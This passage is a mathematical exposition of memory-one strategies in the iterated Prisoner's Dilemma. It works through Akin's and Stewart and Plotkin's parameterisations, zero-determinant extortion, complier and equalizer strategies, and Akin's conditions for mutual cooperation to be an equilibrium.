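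−[(R_1 − P_1)(T_2 − S_2) + (R_2 − P_2)(T_1 − S_1)],

which is never zero if both players face Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. But χ then depends on the choice of units for each player. To work out the coordinates of its own strategy, X also has to know Y's payoffs, which is a real limitation in practice.

### Which values are possible

Four numbers describe a strategy only if the corresponding probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Akin divides this requirement into two parts. The sign constraints require the entries of p̃ to be at most 0 for cc and cd and at least 0 for dc and dd, as noted earlier. The size constraints require every entry to be at most 1 in absolute value.

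Suppose R > P and T > S, as in all three games above. Then the sign constraints make h and k non-negative. Since φ = (k + h)/2 and χ = (k − h)/(k + h), every strategy except Repeat has φ > 0 and −1 ≤ χ ≤ 1. At χ = 1, X never changes its move after cc or dd, and at χ = −1 it never does so after cd or dc.

Dividing γ by −(α + β) gives

κ = [R p_dd + P(1 − p_cc)]/(p_dd + 1 − p_cc).

This is a weighted average of R and P, so κ always lies between them. The weight on R is the chance that X starts cooperating after mutual defection, and the weight on P is the chance that X stops cooperating after mutual cooperation.

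The remaining sign constraints, from cd and dc, limit λ:

(1 − χ)κ + χS − T ≤ λ ≤ (1 − χ)κ + χT − S.

This interval has width (1 + χ)(T − S). For χ = 1/3 and κ = 3 with the conventional payoffs, λ can be anything from −3 to 11/3. At χ = −1 the interval shrinks to a single point.

Zero-determinant strategies must have an interval that contains zero, which narrows the choice of χ. For the donation game, Stewart and Plotkin give the lower limit on χ as the larger of (κ − B)/(κ + C) and (κ + C)/(κ − B). These fractions are reciprocals, so the limit reaches −1 only when both equal −1, at κ = (B − C)/2. With B = 3 and C = 1, a zero-determinant strategy can have χ as low as −1 if κ = 1, but no lower than −1/3 if κ is 0 or 2.

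Once χ, κ and λ satisfy the sign constraints, the size constraints only set an upper limit on φ. Each of the four probability formulas multiplies φ by a quantity that doesn't depend on φ, and 1/φ must be at least as large as the largest of these quantities. For generous tit-for-tat, these quantities are 0, 8/3, 4 and 4/3, so φ can be at most 1/4, which is its actual value. For zero-determinant strategies with κ = B − C in the donation game, the limit is 1/(B + χC). The 2013 paper gives χB/(χC + B), which cannot be right because it would allow the probability p_dc to be 1.5 when B = 3, C = 1 and χ = 1/2.

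### Mixing with Repeat

Any smaller positive φ is also allowed. Mixing p with Repeat, as in the slowed-down tit-for-tat of the last section, multiplies p̃ by a, the probability of following p. This also multiplies φ and all of Akin's weights by a, while χ, κ and λ stay the same.

Akin calls p a top plan if some entry of p̃ is 1 or −1, which means φ is as large as it can be. Every strategy other than Repeat is a mixture of Repeat and exactly one top plan. For example, the slowed-down tit-for-tat has φ = a/5 with the conventional payoffs.

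Every such mixture has the same payoff equation, but the payoffs can differ. For example, suppose Y always does the opposite of X's last move. If X plays generous tit-for-tat, Y earns 2.76 per round and X earns 1.76. If X instead plays the half-and-half mixture with Repeat, (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/6), Y earns 2.85 and X earns 1.85. The share of uneven rounds rises from 0.52 to 0.70, and both sets of numbers satisfy the equation. So φ can affect where play ends up within the set the equation permits, but it doesn't change the set itself.

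### Akin's strip

Because the scale drops out of the payoff equation, Akin removes it to draw the strategies in a plane. He first subtracts S from every payoff and divides by T − S, so that S = 0 and T = 1. The conventional values become R = 3/5 and P = 1/5. Then he divides α, β and δ by γ and plots

x = α/γ and y = β/γ.

Changing the payoffs makes it possible to divide by γ for always defect. In the donation game with its usual payoffs, P = 0 and γ = p_dd, so always defect has γ = 0. When S = 0 and P is positive, γ is positive for every strategy except those with both p_cc = 1 and p_dd = 0.

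In these coordinates x + y = −1/κ, where κ is in the new units. Since κ lies between P and R, the points lie between the parallel lines x + y = −1/P and x + y = −1/R. They also satisfy y ≤ x, because χ is at least −1. These conditions define a strip that is closed at one end and extends without limit down and to the right. Akin calls it the Strategy Strip.

| Place in the strip | Equation | Strategies there |
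|---|---|---|
| Upper edge | x + y = −1/R | κ = R, p_cc = 1 |
| Lower edge | x + y = −1/P | κ = P, p_dd = 0 |
| Closed end | y = x | χ = −1 |
| Vertical axis | x = 0 | χ = 0 |

Self-cooperators, which Akin calls agreeable, and self-defectors, which he calls firm, therefore occupy opposite edges. The value of κ is constant along lines parallel to these edges, and χ is constant along rays from the origin because χ = −x/y.

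With the conventional payoffs, the edges are x + y = −5/3 and x + y = −5. Generous tit-for-tat, at (5/6, −5/2), and always cooperate, at (−1/2, −7/6), are on the upper edge. Always defect, at (−3/2, −7/2), is on the lower edge. Always cooperate and always defect have the same χ, so they lie on the same ray.

A point in the strip does not fix the scale or δ/γ. Akin shows that δ/γ must lie between −1 − x and −1 − y, so a zero-determinant strategy exists at a point only if y ≤ −1 ≤ x. Always cooperate's point satisfies this condition, although always cooperate is not zero-determinant. Always defect's point does not satisfy it, because its x is below −1.

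### Where the coordinates break down

Tit-for-tat and Grim are missing from the strip because they have p_cc = 1 and p_dd = 0. This makes α + β = 0 and γ = 0, so κ is 0/0, which is undefined. The points on the ray for a given χ move further out as χ approaches 1, and they would be infinitely far away at χ = 1.

Akin treats these strategies separately, as a square with p_cd and p_dc as its sides. The corners are Repeat, Grim, tit-for-tat and (1, 1, 1, 0), which he calls Lame. Akin's four weights are well defined throughout the square. Stewart and Plotkin's equation also works everywhere except at Repeat, because it multiplies κ by 1 − χ = 0, and it simplifies to

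s_Y − s_X + λ(v_cd + v_dc) = 0.

Tit-for-tat has λ = 0, which gives the equal payoffs described in the last section. If X plays Grim and the payoffs take their conventional values, X's lead is five times the share of uneven rounds, all of which are dc.

Near the square, tiny changes in p can move κ from P to R. Suppose a tit-for-tat player makes mistakes with small probability ε. If mistakes happen only when the player means to cooperate, the strategy is (1 − ε, 0, 1 − ε, 0) and κ = P. If they happen only when the player means to defect, it is (1, ε, 1, ε) and κ = R. If they are equally likely in both cases, κ = (R + P)/2. These values hold however small ε is, so κ means little for a strategy close to tit-for-tat unless one also says how close χ is to 1.

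Akin's version also fails for some payoffs. If R = P, every combination of the four vectors has equal entries at cc and dd. Since p̃_cc is never positive and p̃_dd is never negative, the only strategies with coordinates are those where both are zero. Likewise, if T = S, the two payoff vectors are identical and only strategies with p_cd = 1 and p_dc = 0 have coordinates. In both cases, each strategy that has coordinates has infinitely many sets of them.

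Dividing by β also fails when β is zero, as it always is for Repeat. For other strategies, β = −(k + h)/2 can be zero only if h and k have opposite signs, which requires (R − P)(T − S) < 0. If R < P and T < S, h and k are both negative or zero, so φ is negative, and swapping the names of the two moves makes it positive again.

The game R = 3, S = 5, T = 0, P = 1, which swaps the conventional values of S and T, is an example with opposite signs. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. With the conventional values, the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) fixes the opponent's payoff at 2. Here it has p̃ = −(S_X − 2 × **1**)/3, so β = 0 and the payoff equation becomes s_X = 2, which means that X fixes its own payoff. Stewart and Plotkin's equation cannot express this because its coefficient on s_Y is always 1.

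Stewart and Plotkin say their parameters describe arbitrary two-by-two games, which is slightly too broad. The parameters do work for the donation game and for Stewart and Plotkin's variant, in which a lone cooperator recovers part of the benefit, because R − P and T − S are both positive in these games when B > C, whatever fraction the cooperator recovers.

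## What each parameter does to the two payoffs

Stewart and Plotkin's payoff equation is easier to interpret with κ subtracted from both payoffs:

s_Y − κ = χ(s_X − κ) − λ(v_cd + v_dc).

The two payoffs can be plotted as a point, with s_X on the horizontal axis and s_Y on the vertical. With the conventional values, this point always lies in the quadrilateral with corners at (3, 3) for cc, (0, 5) for cd, (5, 0) for dc and (1, 1) for dd. X's strategy confines the point to part of this quadrilateral, and Y's strategy determines where in that part it lies.

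### Strategies that force a line

If λ = 0, X's strategy is zero-determinant and the last term vanishes. The payoff pairs then lie on a straight line with slope χ, so Y's payoff changes by χ when X's rises by 1. The line crosses the diagonal s_X = s_Y at the point where both payoffs equal κ. Tit-for-tat's line is the diagonal itself, so it has no single κ.

If Y always defects, the payoffs lie on the left edge of the quadrilateral, between (0, 5) and (1, 1). If Y always cooperates, they lie on the right edge, between (3, 3) and (5, 0). *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) shows that X can enforce a line if and only if it meets both edges. The slope of such a line is at least −2/3 if it crosses the diagonal at 3, and at least −1/4 if it crosses at 1.

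X cannot fix its own payoff, because that would require a vertical line, and X earns at most 1 on the left edge and at least 3 on the right. Press and Dyson reached the same conclusion algebraically. When they solved for a strategy that sets X's own score, the only solution with valid probabilities was Repeat.

Three kinds of zero-determinant strategy have names. The examples use the conventional values, and the last two columns give (s_X, s_Y).

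| Kind | κ | χ | Example | Y always defects | Y always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | P | 0 < χ < 1 | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | (1, 1) | (3.73, 1.91) |
| Complier | R | 0 < χ < 1 | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | (0.69, 2.23) | (3, 3) |
| Equalizer | P to R | 0 | (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (0.75, 2) | (3.67, 2) |

Hilbe and colleagues worked out in 2012 that the zero-determinant strategies form a three-dimensional set, and that the extortion strategies and the equalizers each form a two-dimensional set within it. These dimensions follow directly from these coordinates, because setting λ = 0 leaves three free parameters, and also fixing κ or χ leaves two.

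### Extortion

When κ = P, the equation becomes s_X − P = (s_Y − P)/χ. X's surplus over the payoff for mutual defection is 1/χ times Y's, and 1/χ is Press and Dyson's extortion factor. The extortion strategy in the table is their example with a factor of 3. If Y always cooperates, X's surplus is 2.73 and Y's is 0.91.

Y can lower X's payoff by defecting, but only by lowering its own as well. Both payoffs are highest when Y cooperates in every round, so a Y that tries only to raise its own payoff ends up raising X's more. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own score against an extortionate strategy with a factor of 5. In all ten runs that they plotted, the opponent ended up at full cooperation, with 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. They did not prove that this always happens.

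There is a limit to what X can gain this way. With the conventional values, the payoffs when Y always cooperates are

s_X = (13 + 2χ)/(3 + 2χ) and s_Y = (3 + 12χ)/(3 + 2χ).

As χ falls towards 0, X's payoff rises towards 13/3, but Y's falls towards 1, which Y could get by always defecting, so Y has almost no reason to cooperate. In a Snowdrift game, χ cannot fall as far. The right edge of the quadrilateral ends at (T, S), and S is above P, so a line from (P, P) that reaches this edge has a slope of at least (S − P)/(T − P). With R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0, the slope is at least 1/5, so the extortion factor cannot exceed 5.

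Unlike Press and Dyson's simulated opponent, people may refuse an unfair split even when refusing lowers their own payoff. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes laboratory experiments that paired people with computer programs. Both the extortionate and the generous programs enforced their payoff relations. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Those two conditions matter because a person who thinks the opponent might relent has a reason to hold out.

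### Compliers

With κ = R, the same algebra applies to losses, giving R − s_X = (R − s_Y)/χ. If cooperation lapses, X falls short of R by more than Y does. Against the complier in the table, a constant defector gets 2.23, 0.77 less than R, and X falls three times as far below R.

Akin calls these strategies compliers, and Stewart and Plotkin call them generous. Stewart and Plotkin's term also covers strategies with other values of λ, provided that κ = R and χ > 0. Akin uses "generous" for strategies with p_cd > 0 and p_dd > 0, which sometimes cooperate after the opponent defects. Compliers with χ < 1 are generous in both senses.

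A zero-determinant strategy can have any κ from P to R. If χ is between 0 and 1, X's payoff is always further from κ than Y's, on the same side. With κ = 2 and χ = 1/3, for example, X is ahead whenever the payoffs are above 2 and behind whenever they are below 2. An extortioner is never behind because its line starts at κ and goes up, and a complier is never ahead because its line ends at κ. If χ is negative, the payoffs are on opposite sides of κ, so when one player gains, the other loses.

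### Equalizers

An equalizer's line is horizontal because Y gets κ whatever Y does. X's payoff still depends on how much Y cooperates, and ranges from 0.75 to 3.67 for the equalizer in the table. Y has no selfish reason to prefer one of these outcomes over another.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X can choose any κ from P to R. In the Snowdrift game, κ must be at least S, because a Y who always cooperates gets at least S in every round.

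Press and Dyson point out that X could also vary κ over time to train Y. If X raises κ whenever Y's last thousand moves show some arbitrary pattern, Y gains by learning the pattern. X has to change κ slowly, because Y's average payoff takes many rounds to settle at each new value. Two players who both understand the method could agree to set each other's payoff to R. Neither could then gain by defecting, because neither can influence its own payoff.

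### When both players force a line

If Y also uses a zero-determinant strategy, the payoffs have to satisfy two linear equations at once. Writing κ_X and χ_X for X's parameters and κ_Y and χ_Y for Y's, these are

s_Y − κ_X = χ_X(s_X − κ_X)
s_X − κ_Y = χ_Y(s_Y − κ_Y).

Two lines normally cross at one point. Akin solved the equations in his own coordinates, and in Stewart and Plotkin's parameters the solution is

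s_X = [(1 − χ_Y)κ_Y + χ_Y(1 − χ_X)κ_X]/(1 − χ_X χ_Y),

with the subscripts swapped for s_Y. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

s_Y − s_X = (1 − χ_X)(1 − χ_Y)(κ_X − κ_Y)/(1 − χ_X χ_Y).

If both slopes are below 1 and they are not both −1, every factor except κ_X − κ_Y is positive, so the player with the higher κ earns less. If κ_X = κ_Y, both players earn that shared κ, whatever their slopes. This is why Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen call κ the baseline payoff, the payoff a zero-determinant player would get against a copy of itself. Two extortioners both have κ = P, so each earns P against the other.

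Suppose X is the extortioner from the table and Y is the complier. Both have χ = 1/3, with κ_X = 1 and κ_Y = 3, so X earns 2.5 and Y earns 1.5. X wins the match but would earn 3 by switching to steady cooperation. Akin recommends the complier's strategy as a reply to extortion. It is a credible invitation to cooperate, because an opponent who declines earns less than R. The argument assumes that X is watching and can change its strategy. If X's strategy is fixed, Y would do better to give in and earn 1.91.

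The exception is when both slopes are −1, because the two equations are then the same. With the conventional values, the strategy (4/5, 1, 0, 3/5) has χ = −1 and κ = 2.5, so it enforces s_X + s_Y = 5. A player using it repeats their own move after any round in which the two players moved differently. Two players who use it can therefore get stuck in dc forever, with X earning 5 and Y earning 0, or in cd with the payoffs reversed.

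### Uneven rounds shift the line

When λ is not zero, the payoffs also depend on the share of uneven rounds, u = v_cd + v_dc. For a given s_X, Y's payoff is λu below the line if λ is positive and |λ|u above it if λ is negative. Since u is between 0 and 1, the payoff pairs lie in a band of vertical width |λ| on one side of the line.

Lowering the third entry of the equalizer (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to 1/4, as in the last section, gives λ = 5/9. For any given s_X, Y's payoff can then vary by at most 5/9. The meaning of κ becomes narrower when λ is not zero. It is the payoff that both players would get if there were no uneven rounds. Stewart and Plotkin show that a player who meets a copy of itself earns

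κ − λu/(1 − χ).

For example, a player who tosses a fair coin every round has χ = −3/7, κ = 2 and λ = −5/7. Half the rounds between two such players are uneven, so each earns 2 + 1/4 = 2.25.

The share u can't take every value from 0 to 1 at every pair of payoffs, so the band is usually wider than the region that play can reach. Stewart and Plotkin list the restrictions:

|s_X − s_Y| ≤ u(T − S)
2P + u(S + T − 2P) ≤ s_X + s_Y ≤ 2R − u(2R − S − T).

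The first holds because only uneven rounds can separate the players' payoffs, and the second because every other round adds either 2R or 2P to the total. With the conventional values, the players can average 2.9 each only if at most a fifth of rounds are uneven.

Even with these restrictions, the equation can allow payoffs that Y can't achieve. McAvoy and Nowak plot the reachable payoffs for the strategy (0.7881, 0.8888, 0.4686, 0.0792) with the conventional values. Its coordinates are about χ = −0.11, κ = 1.54 and λ = −2.43. The equation and the restrictions together allow a quadrilateral of payoffs. At one corner the players always make the same move, and at another they always make different moves. Y can't bring about either pattern against an X who randomizes, so the reachable region lacks both corners.

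A strategy with nonzero λ can still enforce a line. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen note that every unconditional strategy, which cooperates with the same probability after every outcome, does so even when it is not zero-determinant. Against always cooperate, the payoffs lie on the edge from (3, 3) to (0, 5), which has slope −2/3, but χ for always cooperate is −3/7. The two differ because u is a linear function of s_X here, so the λ term tilts the line. χ is reliably the slope only when λ = 0 or when u is constant, as it is for the coin tosser.

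### Win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), is a good test of the coordinates because λ matters so much. With the conventional values, χ = −3/7, κ = 3 and λ = 15/7, so

s_Y − 3 = −(3/7)(s_X − 3) − (15/7)u.

Akin's identity for this strategy is v_cd = v_dd, so any long-run play is a mixture of three patterns: cc, dc, and equal shares of cd and dd. These patterns are the corners of a triangle in the plot.

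| Pattern | u | s_X | s_Y if λ were 0 | Shift due to λ | Actual s_Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cc | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half cd, half dd | 1/2 | 0.5 | 4.07 | −1.07 | 3 |
| All dc | 1 | 5 | 2.14 | −2.14 | 0 |

Y can produce the second pattern by always defecting. Without the λ term, the negative slope would reward Y for this, since X's low payoff would go with 4.07 for Y. The λ term removes exactly the excess, so Y gets 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. (The next section explains why this makes win-stay lose-shift a borderline case as an equilibrium.)

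The third pattern arises if X is defecting while Y cooperates. X keeps defecting because it earns T, so Y gets 0 for as long as Y keeps cooperating.

Y can steer play from any of these patterns to any other in a few rounds. By spending long blocks of time in each, Y can produce any payoff pair in the triangle. If s_X = 3, for example, s_Y can be anything from 1.33 to 3, a spread of 1.67, compared with the upper limit of 15/7, or about 2.14. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen plotted this strategy's payoffs against randomly chosen opponents, the points lay in a polygon, while those for a complier and an extortioner lay on lines.

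In the donation game, Stewart and Plotkin give χ = −C/B for win-stay lose-shift. With B = 3 and C = 1, the other parameters are κ = 2 and λ = 8/3. A constant defector then gets 1.5 against win-stay lose-shift, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation.

### How fast X reacts

The fourth parameter, φ, does not appear in the payoff equation. When φ is small, X usually repeats its last move and responds slowly to Y's moves. Press and Dyson call its value "irrelevant", except that at the extremes the players are more likely to get stuck in very long duels. If Y always defects or always cooperates, φ has no effect on the long-run payoffs, because it multiplies X's rates of switching to and from cooperation by the same factor. Akin's solution for two zero-determinant players doesn't contain φ either.

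But φ does affect how long two cooperating players take to recover from a mistake. Suppose both players use the same complier, with φ as large as possible, and one of them defects by accident. The player who defected always cooperates in the next round, because p_dc = 1. The other cooperates with probability p_cd, and if it does, both are back at cc. If it doesn't, they have swapped roles and the process repeats. Akin shows that recovery takes 1/p_cd rounds on average. With the conventional values, the average recovery time depends on χ as follows, where χ = 0 is the equalizer with κ = R and χ = 1 is tit-for-tat.

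| χ | p | Payoff to a constant defector | Average rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 2.23 | 5.5 |
| 1/2 | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 1.89 | 8 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | Never |

A higher χ makes defection less profitable, but it also makes mistakes more expensive.

Now keep χ at 1/3 and reduce φ for both players. One might expect recovery simply to slow down, but solving Akin's recovery-time equations shows that it speeds up at first:

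| φ as a share of its maximum | p | Average rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.18, 1, 0.36) | 5.5 |
| 3/4 | (1, 0.39, 0.75, 0.27) | 4.2 |
| 1/2 | (1, 0.59, 0.5, 0.18) | 5.1 |
| 1/10 | (1, 0.92, 0.1, 0.04) | 21.8 |

When φ is at its maximum, the players react so strongly that they keep swapping roles. If φ is slightly smaller, a player is more likely to go on cooperating after the other's defection, which breaks the cycle. If φ is very small, both players take a long time to change their moves, and the recovery time grows roughly in proportion to 1/φ.

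## When mutual cooperation is an equilibrium

Two players with p_cc = 1 who both open with cooperation stay at cc and earn R each. That alone doesn't make cooperation stable, because Always Cooperate also has p_cc = 1, and an opponent can earn T in every round against it by defecting. Stability also depends on how X behaves after the other three outcomes, and Akin found exact limits on p_cd, p_dc and p_dd.

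### Nash type and good

Suppose that X's strategy has p_cc = 1. Akin calls it Nash type if no opponent can earn more than R against it in the long run. He calls it good if, in addition, Y can earn R only when X does too:

s_Y ≥ R implies s_Y = s_X = R.

If both players open with cooperation and use Nash-type strategies, each earns R and neither can gain by switching, even if their strategies differ. The requirement that p_cc = 1 excludes strategies such as always defect, which would otherwise count as good because it holds every opponent to P or less.

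The equalizer (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) shows why the two definitions differ. With the conventional payoffs, it gives Y exactly 3 whatever Y does, so it is Nash type. But if Y always defects, half of all rounds end in cd and half in dd, so X earns only 0.5 while Y still earns 3. Against the complier (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), always defecting would earn Y only 2.23. The complier is good, so Y has to cooperate to earn 3.

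X can play a good strategy and still earn less than Y, as the complier does against a constant defector. *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that Y's behaviour in such cases, which evolutionary game theorists call spite, makes no sense if Y wants to maximise its own payoff. It can be an advantage in an evolving population, however, because success there is relative. The definitions also ignore anything Y gains from early defections.

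### The two inequalities

Akin's theorem covers every strategy with p_cc = 1 except Repeat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a strategy is Nash type if and only if

(T − R) p_dc ≤ (R − S)(1 − p_cd)
(T − R) p_dd ≤ (R − P)(1 − p_cd).

It is good if and only if both inequalities are strict. With the conventional payoffs, they become 2p_dc ≤ 3(1 − p_cd) and p_dd ≤ 1 − p_cd. Both limit how readily X returns to cooperation after defecting, and the limits are tighter when X is more likely to keep cooperating after the other player defects. If the three probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the strategy is Nash-type with probability 23/54, or about 43 per cent.

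The proof starts from the difference between Y's payoff and R:

s_Y − R = (T − R)v_cd − (R − S)v_dc − (R − P)v_dd.

Y gets more than R only in cd rounds, so the question is how many of these it can have. When p_cc = 1, the identity v · p̃ = 0 gives the answer:

(1 − p_cd)v_cd = p_dc v_dc + p_dd v_dd.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − p_cd and substituting the second removes v_cd:

(1 − p_cd)(s_Y − R) = E_dc v_dc + E_dd v_dd,

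where

E_dc = (T − R)p_dc − (R − S)(1 − p_cd)
E_dd = (T − R)p_dd − (R − P)(1 − p_cd).

The theorem's inequalities are E_dc ≤ 0 and E_dd ≤ 0. Suppose first that p_cd < 1. If both inequalities hold, the right side of the equation is never positive, so s_Y cannot exceed R. If both are strict, s_Y can reach R only if v_dc = v_dd = 0. The identity then gives v_cd = 0, so v_cc = 1 and both players earn R.

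If p_cd = 1, the left side is zero for any s_Y, so the equation does not limit Y's payoff. An X that opens with cooperation then never stops cooperating with a constant defector, and Y earns T in every round, so no strategy with p_cd = 1 is Nash type. The inequalities rule out all of these strategies except Repeat. When p_cd = 1, they require p_dc = p_dd = 0, which Repeat satisfies, so the theorem has to exclude it by name.

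For tit-for-tat, the first inequality is T − R ≤ R − S. The strict version is equivalent to 2R > T + S, the extra condition in the definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so this condition is exactly what makes tit-for-tat good.

### Two opponents that expose every failure

Proving the other half of the theorem requires an opponent who succeeds whenever an inequality fails. Akin needs only two strategies, always defect and (0, 1, 1, 1), which defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise. Their payoffs are easy to work out if p_cc = 1 and p_cd < 1.

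| Y's strategy | Long-run outcomes | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | cd and dd in the ratio p_dd : 1 − p_cd | R + E_dd/(1 − p_cd + p_dd) |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | cc, cd and dc in the ratio p_dc : p_dc : 1 − p_cd | R + E_dc/(1 − p_cd + 2p_dc) |

Both denominators are positive, so always defect earns more than R exactly when E_dd > 0, and (0, 1, 1, 1) earns more than R exactly when E_dc > 0. If E_dd or E_dc is zero, the corresponding strategy earns Y exactly R. Play does not stay at cc against either opponent, so the average of the two players' payoffs is below R. If either opponent earns at least R, then X earns less than R, so X's strategy is not good.

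Each inequality compares a gain with a loss. If Y plays (0, 1, 1, 1), it defects once and gains T − R, then returns to cooperating. With probability 1 − p_cd, X defects in response. Y then gets S instead of R until X cooperates again, which takes 1/p_dc rounds on average. The first inequality holds when the expected loss, (1 − p_cd)(R − S)/p_dc, is at least as large as the gain.

If Y always defects, play alternates between runs of cd and runs of dd. A run of cd lasts 1/(1 − p_cd) rounds on average, and Y gains T − R in each round. A run of dd lasts 1/p_dd rounds on average, and Y loses R − P in each round. The second inequality means that Y's average loss over a run of dd is at least as large as its average gain over a run of cd.

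Both tests are necessary. With the conventional payoffs, if X plays (1, 1/2, 1, 1/4), a constant defector earns only 2.33, but (0, 1, 1, 1) earns 3.2 and leaves X with 2.2. X retaliates half the time and for only one round, so Y gains 2 points by defecting and loses an average of only 1.5 to the retaliation. Against (1, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4), the strategy (0, 1, 1, 1) earns only 2.67, but a constant defector earns 3.4.

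Christian Hilbe suggested to Akin another way to state the result for memory-one opponents. If X's strategy is good, any Y with q_cc < 1 earns less than R. If X's strategy is not good, at least one of the two test opponents earns R or more while X earns less than R.

### The test in coordinates

The inequalities are simpler in the coordinates built from payoffs. When p_cc = 1, substituting the formulas for the probabilities into E_dc and E_dd gives

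E_dc = −φ(T − S)[λ + χ(2R − T − S)]
E_dd = −φ(R − P)[λ + χ(T − S)].

Since φ, T − S and R − P are all positive, a strategy with p_cc = 1 other than Repeat is Nash type if and only if

λ ≥ −χ(2R − T − S) and λ ≥ −χ(T − S).

The strategy is good if both inequalities are strict. In Akin's original weights, the inequalities are α ≥ δ/(T − S) and α ≥ δ/(2R − T − S). The scale φ doesn't affect the result, so mixing a strategy with Repeat never changes whether that strategy is good.

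For the donation game, Stewart and Plotkin derived the strict conditions λ > −(B − C)χ and λ > −(B + C)χ. They proved that these conditions suffice for a strategy with κ = B − C to be good, but checked the converse only numerically. The converse follows from the two test opponents, because one of them succeeds whenever a condition fails.

T − S is larger than 2R − T − S, and both are positive, so only one condition matters for any given χ. With the conventional payoffs, the conditions are λ ≥ −χ and λ ≥ −5χ. If χ is positive, the first is stricter, and X may be somewhat lenient after uneven rounds, with λ as low as −χ. If χ is negative, the second is stricter. A negative χ on its own would reward Y for lowering X's payoff, so X must offset it with a λ of at least 5|χ|. Zero-determinant strategies have λ = 0, so they are good if χ > 0, Nash type but not good if χ = 0, and neither if χ < 0.

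With χ on the horizontal axis and λ on the vertical, the strategies with p_cc = 1, apart from Repeat, fill a triangle with corners at (−1, 1), (1, −5) and (1, 5). The Nash-type strategies fill a four-sided region covering just over half of the triangle. The region's lower boundary falls from the left to the origin with slope −5, then continues to the right with slope −1. The region's corners are all recognizable strategies.

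| Corner (χ, λ) | Top strategy there (largest φ) | Good? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3), the equalizer with κ = R | No |
| (−3/7, 15/7) | (1, 0, 0, 1), win-stay lose-shift | No |
| (1, 5) | (1, 0, 0, 0), Grim | Yes |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1/3, 1, 0), which Akin calls Edge | No |

The good strategies are all those in this region except the ones on the two sides that meet at the origin. Tit-for-tat, at (1, 0), is on the right-hand side and is good. Generous tit-for-tat, at (1/3, −1/3), is on the lower side, between the origin and Edge, so it is not good.

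### Which named strategies pass

The table shows the two test opponents' payoffs against each strategy. With the conventional payoffs, a strategy is Nash type if neither test opponent gets more than 3, and good if both get less than 3. The table includes firm-but-fair, which cooperates except after it has been exploited. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, describe it as successful in evolutionary simulations of games where players take turns.

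| X's strategy | p | Always defect earns | (0, 1, 1, 1) earns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 4 | Neither |
| Equalizer with κ = R | (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) | 3 | 3 | Nash type only |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | 2.33 | 3 | Nash type only |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 | Nash type only |
| Firm-but-fair | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 3 | 2.67 | Nash type only |
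| Complier with χ = 1/3 | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 2.23 | 2.84 | Good |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.67 | Good |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Good |

Generous tit-for-tat is on the boundary by design. Its g is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which are the largest values that the first and second inequalities allow for a strategy of the form (1, g, 1, g). It therefore forgives as often as an equilibrium strategy of this form can, and any strategy of this form with a smaller g is good. In the donation game the two limits coincide and generous tit-for-tat becomes an equalizer. Stewart and Plotkin list it among the good strategies, although it does not satisfy their strict inequalities.

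Win-stay lose-shift gives a constant defector the average of T and P, so it is Nash type if T + P ≤ 2R and good if T + P < 2R. The two sides are equal under the conventional payoffs. In the donation game, the condition for being good is B > 2C. With C = 1, win-stay lose-shift is good if B = 3. It is not good if B = 1.5, because a constant defector then earns 0.75 against it, compared with 0.5 for mutual cooperation.

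Strategies on the boundary are fragile if X doesn't know Y's payoffs exactly. If Y's temptation payoff is 5.1 instead of 5, the (0, 1, 1, 1) player earns about 3.04 against generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, and a constant defector earns 3.05 against win-stay lose-shift. Neither strategy is then Nash type. As Akin's 2015 paper points out, the inequalities depend on Y's payoffs and not on X's at all. The paper calls equalizers "really unusable" for this reason and recommends strategies of the form

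(1, ε, 1 − ε, ε)

with ε small. The first inequality then always holds strictly, and the second does if ε < (R − P)/(T − P), where the payoffs are Y's. With the conventional values the limit is 1/2, so a player who picks ε = 0.1 has plenty of room for error. A constant defector earns 1.4 against this strategy, and the (0, 1, 1, 1) player earns 2.67.

The results for tit-for-tat and Grim depend on Akin's convention that the opening move is part of the strategy. The upper limit on the opponent's payoff holds for any opening moves, but an equilibrium at R also requires the two players to earn R from each other. Two tit-for-tat or Grim players do so if they open with cooperation and never make mistakes, but not under the convention of vanishing errors. Two generous tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift players reach cc from any opening.

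### Recovering from mistakes

Akin proves that if both players use Nash-type strategies that are generous in his sense (p_cd and p_dd both positive), play returns to cc after any mistake.

From dd, both players cooperate with positive probability, so the next outcome can be cc. From cd, X may either cooperate or defect, because p_cd is strictly between 0 and 1. If Y cooperates, the next outcome can be cc. If Y defects, it can be dd, and cc can follow. The same holds for dc with the roles reversed. From any outcome, then, play has a positive probability of reaching cc within two rounds, so it eventually reaches cc with probability 1. It stays there because both players have p_cc = 1.

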